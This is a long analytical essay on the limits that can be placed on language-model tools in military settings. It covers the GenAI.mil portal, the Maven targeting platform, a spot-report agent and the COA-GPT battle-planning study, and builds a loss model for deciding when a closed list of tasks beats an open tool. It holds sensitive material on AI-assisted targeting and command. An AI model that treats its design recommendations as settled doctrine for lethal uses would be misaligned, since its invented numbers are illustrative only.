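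The portal began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Its clearest limit is on data. All three models are cleared for non-public information that is sensitive but unclassified (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Within that limit, the range of uses is very wide. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists suggested uses such as planning disaster relief, reconciling supply updates and drafting transport requirements. A supply officer could therefore draft the sergeant's ration order there, but somebody would still have to send it.

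Harper also reports a plan to put these models on the secret and top-secret networks. This would give them access to far more sensitive material, but would not by itself determine what they are allowed to do with it.

*Launch of Agent Designer*, an official note from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), invites all three million staff to build agents without writing code. The agents can use various data sources and carry out multi-step tasks, and builders can share them with their teams "for immediate deployment". The note's examples are after-action reports, memos and financial analysis. It mentions no approval step before sharing and no list of permitted actions.

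In April 2026, research official Jacob Glassman said staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The Department of War (2026) later counted "hundreds of thousands" built in the portal's first six months.

Reviewing the first 100,000 agents for ten minutes each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Most of these agents probably just rewrite documents and don't need such a review. Reviewing the functions that the platform offers to all agents would be more practical, because a single allowlist of those functions would limit every agent, including those that nobody has reviewed.

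Glassman also told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gained, and compared measuring it to measuring what offices gained from replacing typewriters with PCs. Errors are easier to measure, because a reviewer can compare 300 finished reports with their source documents and count the mistakes.

Some uses of the portal are more like the support desk. Vincent quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's work as saying that staff can set ChatGPT up for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. A travel form has fixed fields, so software could check every entry before submitting it, but without that check the form is only a soft limit in the prompt.

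A shortage of computing capacity may push the Pentagon towards narrower tools. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that capacity was running short and that models needed to be "fit for purpose" and the right size for their jobs. He also said the department was looking at how to change its approach to agents. A small model would save computing power on a job like the support desk's, but the spacecraft tests suggest it could get many more forms wrong than a large one.

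### Limits written into contracts

OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon set a different kind of limit, by the company's own account. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI said the contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* also mentions "built-in safety controls", which could mean anything from training a model to refuse some requests to running software that blocks them.

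An executor's allowlist restricts which functions can run, and software can instantly check whether a function is on the list. A contract restricts purposes, which are harder to check because software usually can't tell what a document is for. For example, a summary of traffic on a road could help someone plan a relief convoy or an ambush. A ban on a purpose can apply to every agent that anyone builds, but enforcing it depends on people noticing breaches.

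The wording is also ambiguous. The support desk sends ambulances, so its decisions are high-stakes. If the executor holds each evacuation order until the sergeant confirms it, lawyers might disagree about whether the sergeant made the decision or only agreed to the software's. A schema can't settle that dispute, but it can show exactly what the sergeant confirmed.

Contract limits also last only as long as both sides accept them. The Pentagon had planned to add Anthropic's Claude to GenAI.mil, but according to Vincent, Anthropic insisted on terms against its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for all "lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless". An army that runs its own executor can add or remove limits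 without anyone else's agreement.

### Maven

The Maven Smart System is harder to classify because it is a platform for many applications, only some of which may involve a language model. The US government owns it and Palantir develops it. Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. In one interface, users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Stanley also described newer uses in logistics, supply, readiness and budgeting.

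Until October 2026, the Marine Corps' licence for Maven covered only certain commands, on a secret network. The new licence lets every Marine command and organisation, including the reserves, use Maven on any applicable network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). These limits on who may log in and where matter for security, but they don't show which actions the software will accept from a Marine who has logged in, or from a model working on that Marine's behalf.

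Human approval is often the last limit on a targeting system, and its strength depends partly on how much time people have to check each target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the approvals evenly and done all the checking that day, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. But planners may well have prepared many of the targets long before, which would have left much more time, so the strike rate alone isn't enough to judge how carefully anyone checked them.

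Terrill reports that a Maven application has also replaced the Marines' manual process for filing situation reports. A fixed form is promising for this job because situation reports already translated well into computer formats in the 1990s. Terrill doesn't say which fields the application has, whether a model fills any of them in, or who checks a report before it is sent.

### A report in 90 seconds

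A spot report is a short message about something that has just happened. American soldiers traditionally give one in a set order, starting with the size of a group and what it is doing, so a designer could easily turn it into a task schema. The Spot Report Agent came from the GenAI.mil Task Force, which the Pentagon created to speed up adoption of the GenAI.mil portal (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

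Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force, described the agent at a conference in November 2026. His team built it with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military for the White House's World Cup task force. He said it cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to the trade news site MeriTalk, but this is a developer's claim about his own tool. MeriTalk doesn't give an error rate, list the report's fields or say whether anyone approves a report before it goes out. The agent seems to belong near the closed end because it has one narrow job, but nothing in the account shows that software enforces a form.

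The missing error rate matters more than the exact time saved. Suppose that one report in ten were so bad that someone had to write it again by hand. The average time would still be only 3.5 minutes:

```
average time = 1.5 + (share rewritten × 20)

one in ten rewritten:  1.5 + 0.1 × 20 =  3.5 minutes
half rewritten:        1.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 11.5 minutes
```

The agent would therefore save time at almost any plausible error rate, as long as people catch the errors. The greater harm comes from errors that nobody catches, such as a wrong gate number that sends police to the other side of a stadium. MeriTalk also doesn't say how often people made mistakes when they spent 20 minutes on a report, so the agent could be more or less accurate than they were.

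The task force could find out by having people write some of the same reports by hand and comparing both versions with recordings of the events. It should also say whether the 90 seconds include reading the report through. If they don't, a careful two-minute check would still leave the process more than 16 minutes faster than before.

### Tools that only answer

A developer can also limit a model's sources without restricting its wording. The Army's Staff Sgt. Star chatbot draws on a selected set of approved procedures and system guidance. Recruiters can ask it which waiver an applicant needs or how to process one. According to MeriTalk's report on the same conference, the Army built the chatbot in under three months, and an Army specialist said it reduces demands on senior recruiters.

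MATE works in much the same way and has a published test. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes the tool, which Dantas built for pilots who may have no internet connection. The software splits manuals into pieces of 1,200 characters, finds the five most similar to the question, and passes up to 4,000 characters of that text to a model on the same computer. The prompt tells the model to answer only from that text and to say when a question falls outside it.

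MATE caps what the model can read, but it relies on an instruction to keep answers within that material, which the model might not follow. Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three small models' answers to five questions, and the models averaged 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. All five questions came from the one chapter that MATE had loaded, so the test didn't show whether a model would flag an out-of-scope question.

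Only about three of the five pieces fit within the hard limit of 4,000 characters, which may have made some answers worse. Every pilot gave every model a 3 on one question about the weaknesses of a formation called the Fighting Wing, which led Dantas to suspect that the search had supplied the wrong material. If so, a better model would not have fixed the answer.

A tool with no functions to call can still reveal too much. MeriTalk quotes Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, who imagined a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. If someone asked it which units would face problems over the next 60 days, the answer could be more sensitive than any of the documents behind it. Lee's company sells security products, but the example is sound. An executor's allowlist would not help, because the harm comes from the text itself.

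### Two commands in a simulated battle

Pilots could give spoken commands to aircraft before language models existed. Dantas mentions speech recognition in the F-35 fighter, which lets pilots manage subsystems such as communications and navigation by voice. COA-GPT had a very short list too, but its commands directed whole units in combat. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, of the US Army Research Laboratory, asked versions of GPT-4 to plan an attack across a river. The name comes from "course of action", the military term for a possible plan. The battle took place in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. The model had to give each friendly unit one of two commands:

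```
attack_move_unit      unit  x  y
                      go to a point and fight any enemy on the way

engage_target_unit    unit  target  x  y
                      attack one enemy unit, moving to it if necessary
```

The model wrote its plans in JSON, and software translated the commands into the game's functions. A commander saw the plan as arrows on a map with a short summary, could ask for changes in ordinary language, and approved the final version before the simulation ran.

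Even this list allows far too many plans for anyone to review in advance, so the commander can judge only the plan on the screen. If each of the 16 units simply attacked one of the 17 enemies, there would already be 17^16 combinations, or about 5 × 10^19.

The list also leaves out infiltration, which the Army doctrine extracts in the prompt named as a form of manoeuvre. Neither command lets a unit slip past the enemy without fighting. The commands also have no field for a time or a condition, so one unit can't be told to wait until another has taken a bridge. Yet one sample plan's summary described securing several crossings and *then* making a concentrated attack. A commander who approved that summary would have approved a sequence that the commands couldn't enforce.

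Goecks and Waytowich set these limits in the prompt, and they don't describe constrained decoding or report how many commands were invalid. In their template for the model's answer, the entry for an aviation unit contains a command with an infantry unit's number. Copying that mistake in a game would at worst spoil a run, but an executor for real units would need to check that both numbers in an entry match.

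The game gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy destroyed, and took away 10 for each friendly loss or retreat across a bridge. COA-GPT with text alone scored higher on average than every earlier AI method, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Its plans improved further after two rounds of human feedback, and the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's score. The feedback was the same each time and included specific tactical advice, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, so some of the improvement came from the person who wrote it. Each version was also tested on only five plans, run 50 times in total, in a game with little randomness.

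COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. The score partly obscures this, because destroying one enemy unit offsets losing one friendly unit. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses occurred because each unit received a single command at the start and followed it to the end.

The human expert's results support that explanation. The expert could use only the same two kinds of command, yet had the fewest friendly losses and destroyed the most enemy units. This may be because the expert could give new commands throughout the battle, although an expert may also choose better ones. A fairer test would let COA-GPT revise its commands during the battle, using the same list. If its losses fell, the short list would not have been the main problem. But the commander would then have to keep approving new commands during the fight, with perhaps a few seconds for each.

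## When is a closed list worth its cost, and how should it be built?

Every closed list leaves something out. COA-GPT's two commands didn't cover infiltration, and the support desk's five tasks didn't cover the unexploded shell. A brigade therefore has to weigh the errors its list prevents against the requests the list can't handle.

### The loss from one request

A request that some listed task covers does harm if the desk gets the order wrong. A request that no task covers does harm if the model forces it into a listed form anyway. Otherwise, it costs time while a clerk takes over. The average loss per request is:

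```
loss = c × e × H  +  (1 − c) × [ f × H + (1 − f) × D ]

c   coverage
e   error rate on covered requests                     2%
f   chance that an uncovered request is a forced fit   10%
H   harm from a wrong order                            100
D   cost of the delay when a clerk takes over          5
```

The numbers are invented, and only the relative sizes of the losses matter. A wrong order (100) is 20 times as bad as a handover (5). The average loss is then 2 for a covered request and 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 5 = 14.5 for an uncovered one.

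```
coverage 85%:  0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 14.5 = 3.9
coverage 60%:  0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 14.5 = 7.0
```

Suppose the alternative is an open tool that attempts every request and gets 5% of them wrong, for an average loss of 5.0. The closed list is better at 85% coverage and worse at 60%. The two have equal average losses at 76% coverage, where 14.5 − 12.5c = 5.

Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most.

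| Change | Closed list at 85% coverage | Open tool | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 5.0 | 76% |
| Harm rises to 1,000 | 32.7 | 50.0 | 64% |
| Harm falls to 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Delay cost rises to 20 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 88% |
| Forced fits rise to 40% | 8.2 | 5.0 | 93% |
| Forced fits fall to 2% | 2.7 | 5.0 | 39% |
| Open tool errs 3% of the time | 3.9 | 3.0 | 92% |

The case for the closed list gets stronger as wrong orders do more harm, but only up to a point. With these error rates, the break-even never falls below 62.5%, however bad a wrong order is, because forced fits do the same harm as any other wrong order. If delay does more harm, the open tool becomes more attractive because the caller never has to wait for a clerk.

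The forced-fit rate has the largest effect, and 40% is plausible. In the tests that compared both kinds of error, individual models failed to hold back between 14% and 44% of the requests they should have. A brigade whose desk performs poorly might therefore gain more from a better no-match option than from a longer list.

The least certain number is the open tool's error rate. If it were no higher than the closed tool's error rate on covered requests, the closed list would do worse on average at any coverage below 100%. A brigade would have to run both tools on the same recordings to compare their error rates.

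The formula also omits covered requests that the desk wrongly turns away. If the desk turns away 3.5% of covered requests, roughly Claude Haiku 4.5's rate in the intent tests, the loss at 85% coverage rises by only 0.15.

### What the average leaves out

The average loss measured in a test can leave out a rare disaster. Suppose that one request in 10,000 leads an open tool to cause a harm of 100,000. That adds 10 to its average loss, twice what its ordinary errors add, yet a test of 300 requests would have a 97% chance of missing it. If the disaster requires a function that isn't on the closed list, the executor will block it. This protection can justify a closed list even if it does worse than the open tool on ordinary requests.

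Nor does the average cover a hostile caller, who would choose the most harmful order that the list permits.

Callers change their behaviour too. If sergeants learn that "urgent" rations arrive first, they may all start calling their rations urgent. Some evidence suggests people are more honest than this. Ridley's *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* describes emergency doctors who had to enter a laboratory result when ordering a scan for blood clots in the lungs, and who did so accurately more than 90% of the time. But a doctor's entry can be checked against the true result in the patient's record, while nobody may ever check how badly a platoon needed its rations.

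Callers may also stop asking the desk for anything it has refused before. Coverage measured from the desk's own logs would then rise even though the list had not improved. The brigade should instead measure coverage from radio traffic recorded before the desk opened, and later check whether callers are taking requests to a friend in the supply company.

### Why people go around forms

Hospitals have years of data on closed lists, because doctors order drugs and scans through electronic forms that usually also offer a free-text order. Kandaswamy, Grimes and colleagues counted 667,429 free-text orders at six American hospitals in 2017 (*Free-text CPOE orders used as workaround for communicating medication information*). Of 26,524 sampled orders, 42% contained medication information, which belongs in the structured form.

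Some of these orders contained instructions that the form couldn't express. One was to give a blood-pressure drug, measure again after an hour and give a second drug only if the pressure was still above 175. But 22% of the sample concerned stopping a medication, and only 7% concerned giving one. Doctors could stop a drug through the form, but nurses could easily overlook the change on their screens.

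The support desk has a similar gap, because none of its five tasks cancels an order. If the sergeant says, "Cancel the forty cases of rations for grid four five one, eight eight seven", the details fit the resupply form almost perfectly, so the desk may send forty more cases.

People sometimes work around a closed list even when it has the entry they need. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied nearly 40,000 orders for advanced scans and found free text in 42% of them, according to Radiology Business' *‘Epidemic’ of free-text entry holding back radiology’s efforts to reduce inappropriate imaging*. They then read the free-text orders for the two types of scan that had the most. In 97% of those orders, the menu already had an option that matched what the doctor had typed.

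Interviews with eight doctors and eight nurses in *Clinician Perceptions on the Use of Free-Text Communication Orders* suggest why clinicians write orders in free text. The forms were slow, and entries were hard to find. Some doctors also repeated an order in free text as a safety net, or because colleagues had taught them to. Interviews with sixteen people at one hospital can't show how common each reason is, but a longer list would address only some of them.

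The two hospital studies have different implications for the desk. A language model should help a great deal when the right entry exists but people don't make the effort to find it, as in Pennsylvania, because the model finds it for them. If the form can't express the order, a model can only hide the problem by filling in the form anyway.

### Choosing the tasks

The brigade should start from what soldiers have asked for. Two clerks could go through a thousand recorded requests and group them by the action each one needed, before they see a draft list. If they see the list first, they will tend to put requests into its categories even when they don't fit.

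A few groups will probably account for much of the traffic. Møller, Ersbøll and colleagues (2015), in *Why and when citizens call for emergency help*, analysed two years of calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service, whose dispatchers follow a flowchart with 38 categories. The five most common specific causes made up 48% of the 167,635 fully coded calls. Another 19% were coded as "unclear problem", the largest category, and the other 30 or so categories accounted for the remaining third.

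A fifth of all calls also had no complete code, since dispatchers could bypass the flowchart if, for example, the caller hung up. Only about 64% of calls therefore received a specific cause, even though trained nurses and paramedics were choosing from a long list. That figure doesn't exactly measure the list's coverage, because a caller may have a listed illness but describe it badly. A desk that takes calls from frightened soldiers should expect the same difficulty.

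The loss model gives a rough test for adding a task. Moving a request from uncovered to covered saves 14.5 − 2 = 12.5, so a new task that covers 1% of requests saves 0.125 per request overall. But each addition gives the model one more way to go wrong. At 85% coverage, the saving disappears if the longer list raises the error rate on the other tasks by about 0.15 percentage points:

```
0.85 × 0.0015 × 100 = 0.13
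```

A test of a few thousand requests can't reliably detect such a small rise. For rare, low-stakes tasks, the brigade will usually be guessing whether adding one to the list helps, so it should leave them to the clerk. A rare but grave task, such as the unexploded shell, can still be worth adding, because the harm from delaying it is far greater than 5.

A closed list is more useful when the task follows the same steps every time. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, ambulance call-takers praised their script for cardiac arrest, and one said these calls were the easiest kind because the protocol "actually works".

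### How finely to cut them

Two requests belong in one task if they need the same fields, checks and approval. Water and rations meet this test, so the desk handles both as resupply. Helicopter and road evacuation should be separate tasks because only a helicopter needs a landing site. With a separate form for helicopter evacuation, the desk could require the caller to confirm that an aircraft can land, which would have stopped the order for the two wounded at the bridge.

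Dividing the list into more, narrower tasks lets the executor check each request more strictly, but it also creates more ways to pick the wrong task. With five tasks, there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to mistake one task for another. With 20 tasks there are 380, and with 40 there are 1,560. Most of these mistakes are unlikely, but testers have to find out which are likely.

A request can also fit one task well and contain something more important that the task leaves out. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2014) describes a Danish man who found his 77-year-old mother on the floor. He said she might have a broken arm and mentioned twice that she had severe trouble breathing. The dispatcher filed the call as a possible fracture and sent an ambulance without lights and sirens. She was in cardiac arrest when it arrived.

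Her death was one of 152 that the study's experts reviewed. All were same-day deaths among 94,488 callers whom dispatchers had rated below the highest urgency. The experts judged 18 of the deaths potentially preventable and none definitely preventable. Dispatchers had not used the protocol, or had used it incorrectly, in 13 of the 18, and had filed 7 of the 18 as "unclear problem". The experts knew that every patient had died, which makes mistakes easier to see.

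The support desk could make the same error with a sergeant who orders water and adds that two soldiers have collapsed in the heat. The resupply form fits the water order, so the no-match option won't help. The desk should check every call for casualties, separately from choosing a task, and alert a clerk if it finds any. Copenhagen's dispatchers similarly ask at the start of each call whether the patient is awake and breathing normally.

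They also assign an urgency level to calls about an unclear problem, and Møller and colleagues found that about 15% of those calls got the highest level. The desk's no-match entry needs an urgency field too, because it records only a reason and a clerk with four calls waiting can't tell which to answer first.

### Remarks that change an order

Pilots and air traffic controllers can exchange typed messages over a data link, choosing from a fixed set or adding free text. Boeing's *Inappropriate use of free text* (2015) describes a controller who sends the fixed message telling a crew to contact another control centre, with "AT" and a place name in free text before it. The crew sees a normal instruction to make contact on reaching that place.

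The aircraft's software can't interpret the free text. Some aircraft remind the crew of a condition sent in the proper format, but they give no reminder here. The software may also load the new radio frequency as soon as the crew accepts the message. Loading a frequency early does little harm, but Boeing warns that putting the condition for an altitude change in free text could lead the aircraft to climb too early.

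The people the remark was meant for understood it, but software created a danger by acting on the rest of the message. So it is not always enough to attach the sergeant's own words to a supply order as a note for the clerk. If the note includes "only after the bridge opens", the executor must hold the order until somebody has read the note.

Aviation has adopted part of this as a rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 2. En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* forbids controllers from issuing control instructions as free text.

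Free text also bypasses the checks that justify having a form. American clinics entered 9.3% of their diabetes drug orders as free text, and 92 drug interaction warnings never appeared as a result, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Free-text notes attached to proper orders can also lead to errors. Kazi, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Free Text as Part of Electronic Health Record Orders*, read 329 safety reports about such notes in Pennsylvania. In 18.8%, the note contradicted the order or other information, and in 73.9% the error reached the patient. Staff file these reports when something goes wrong, so the figures don't show how risky an ordinary note is.

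Banning all notes would lose useful information. *Additional Value From Free-Text Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records* found that doctors' free-text entries held much detail that the drop-down list of complaints missed. The desk should therefore keep attaching the sergeant's own words for people to read.

### Tighter limits where mistakes cost more

One set of limits won't suit every task. In the loss model, when a wrong answer does no more harm than a delay, a closed list needs 97% coverage to beat the open tool. The brigade could let a model answer weather questions freely, as long as that model can't call any function that changes anything. Freestone would limit language-model tools to roughly this kind of low-stakes work.

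For everything else, the brigade should consider the harm from a late order as well as the harm from a wrong one.

| Request | If it goes wrong | If it comes late | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Usually little harm | Little harm | Open answers, lookups only |
| Rations within the unit's allowance | A wasted trip | Some hardship | Closed form, with a fixed read-back |
| Diesel to a new delivery point | A convoy in danger | Vehicles may stop | Closed form, and a clerk approves |
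| Medical evacuation | A crew or patient may die | A patient may die | Closed form, caller confirms, clerk joins at once |
| Use of weapons | People die | People may die | No such function on the desk |

Evacuation is the hardest case because a wrong order or a long wait can kill. More approval steps would reduce wrong orders but lengthen the wait, so the desk needs a clerk who can answer immediately rather than another form. Oceanic air traffic control has a similar safeguard. The FAA's *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications* requires a voice backup whenever controllers use the data link.

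A strict protocol can also waste scarce help. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, dispatchers said they followed the protocol to the letter, partly to protect themselves from complaints, and sent ambulances they thought nobody needed. A brigade with two ambulances can't spare them for many such trips. The clerk should be able to overrule the desk in either direction and record the reason, without justifying every departure to a superior.

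### Keeping the list current

Work changes faster than standards do, so people will extend a closed list themselves if it can't be updated quickly. In 2012, pilots and controllers were using a new flight procedure that needed some messages the data link lacked, so they combined fixed messages with free text. Airways New Zealand's *Use of CPDLC Freetext with ADS-B In Trail Procedure* (2012) pointed out that international guidance said to avoid free text of this kind.

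A list can also be too easy to extend. Hospitals prepare bundles of orders for common situations, and some have accumulated hundreds, many of which nobody uses, though each probably seemed sensible when it was added. If the desk's list gained thirty sensible exceptions, an officer could no longer read the schema for a few minutes and say what the tool does, which was much of the reason for closing the list.

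Anyone should be able to propose a task, but the person responsible for the service should approve it. For evacuation, that might be the brigade's senior medical officer. A second person should check the executor's rules, and neither the vendor nor a programmer acting alone should be able to add a function. During an operation, the brigade could approve a temporary task within hours and have it expire after 30 days unless a review of the logs shows that units still need it. The same review should remove permanent tasks that are no longer used, except those kept for rare emergencies.

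How much to retest depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New value in a field, such as another battery type | That field, with requests for similar items |
| New field | The whole form, including requests that omit the new detail |
| New task | Every task, because the new one competes with them all, and unlisted requests |
| New action behind an old task name | The executor's checks, the effects and the original approval |
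| New model | Everything |

The last row applies even if the new model is better. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that strengthening a model's reasoning can make it more likely to invent tools or use unsuitable ones. An upgrade could therefore improve the desk's ration orders but worsen its response to the unexploded shell.

Different units will also run different versions for a while. Suppose one battalion's desk adds a field called `only_if_open` to the resupply form, naming a road that must be open before the trucks leave. The supply company's executor still has the old form. If it ignores fields it doesn't recognise, it will send the trucks even if the road is closed. It should instead reject the order and return the reason to the caller.

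A changed meaning is worse because it produces no visible error. If "urgent" means within two hours in one version and within six in another, an order that uses it still passes every check on both sides. The brigade should never reuse a name for a new meaning. Each order should carry its schema's version number, and the executor should accept only versions it can interpret correctly.

Old formats can stay in use long after a better one exists. The American standard for electronic prescriptions added a structured section for telling patients how to take a drug, but *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* found that most prescriptions still used the 140-character free-text field. The brigade needs a date on which the old version stops working and a clerk ready to deal with units that miss it.

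### A field test

A useful test measures each number in the loss model separately. Many existing tests don't. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) notes that one well-known benchmark reveals wrong values only through a task's final outcome, and that another gives only an overall match rate. For the desk, two experienced clerks should first listen to each recording and agree on what the caller needed, without seeing the model's answer.

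| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all requests that one listed task can express in full |
| Misrouting | Share of covered requests that go to the wrong task |
| Forced fits | Share of uncovered requests that become an order |
| Invented values | Share of details the caller left out that the model fills in anyway |
| Wrongful rejections | Share of covered requests that the desk turns away |
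| Time to handover | Time from the start of the call until a clerk speaks, as a median and for the slowest one in twenty |

Testers should also count wrong values, since the loss model's error rate includes them as well as misrouting. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) separates wrong, missing and superfluous values, and the models it tested differed in which of these errors they made. Of one model's errors in filling in calls, 64% were missing values and 17% were wrong ones. Follow-up questions would help that model far more than one that mostly fills in wrong values.

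The requests that the list doesn't cover should be chosen carefully, because an obvious mismatch is too easy a test. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) argues that models are more likely to call an irrelevant tool when the details of a request happen to fit its fields. The test should include many requests of this kind, such as the order to cancel forty cases of rations.

The sample should also include more uncovered requests than a random sample would contain. In a random sample of 600, coverage of 85% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is good enough. But only 90 of the requests would be uncovered, so if 10% of those were forced fits, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the break-even could then lie between 56% and 84%. Collecting 400 uncovered requests would narrow that range to 69% to 80%.

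Language models can help produce test calls. *DispatchMAS* uses language-model agents to simulate emergency calls across 32 types of complaint. Simulated callers are inexpensive and can be run repeatedly, so they suit the many repeat tests that upkeep requires. But they may talk the way a language model expects people to talk, which would make the desk seem to perform better than it would with real callers. The first test and any major retest should therefore use soldiers.

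The brigade could collect requests under stress during a night exercise with running engines, real radios and tired troops. Each soldier should face a situation, such as a damaged truck and an actor with a leg wound, and receive no suggested wording. The same soldiers should handle similar situations in a quiet room on another day. If forced fits rise from 5% in the quiet room to 20% in the field, an average would not match the rate in either setting.

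Clerks should take the same calls using the same forms, and so should an open tool whose orders are not sent to anyone. The clerks must have their usual workload, because a handover that takes eight seconds with an idle clerk may take three minutes during an attack. Before anyone sees the results, the brigade should write down the forced-fit rate and the handover time at which it would remove evacuation from the desk.
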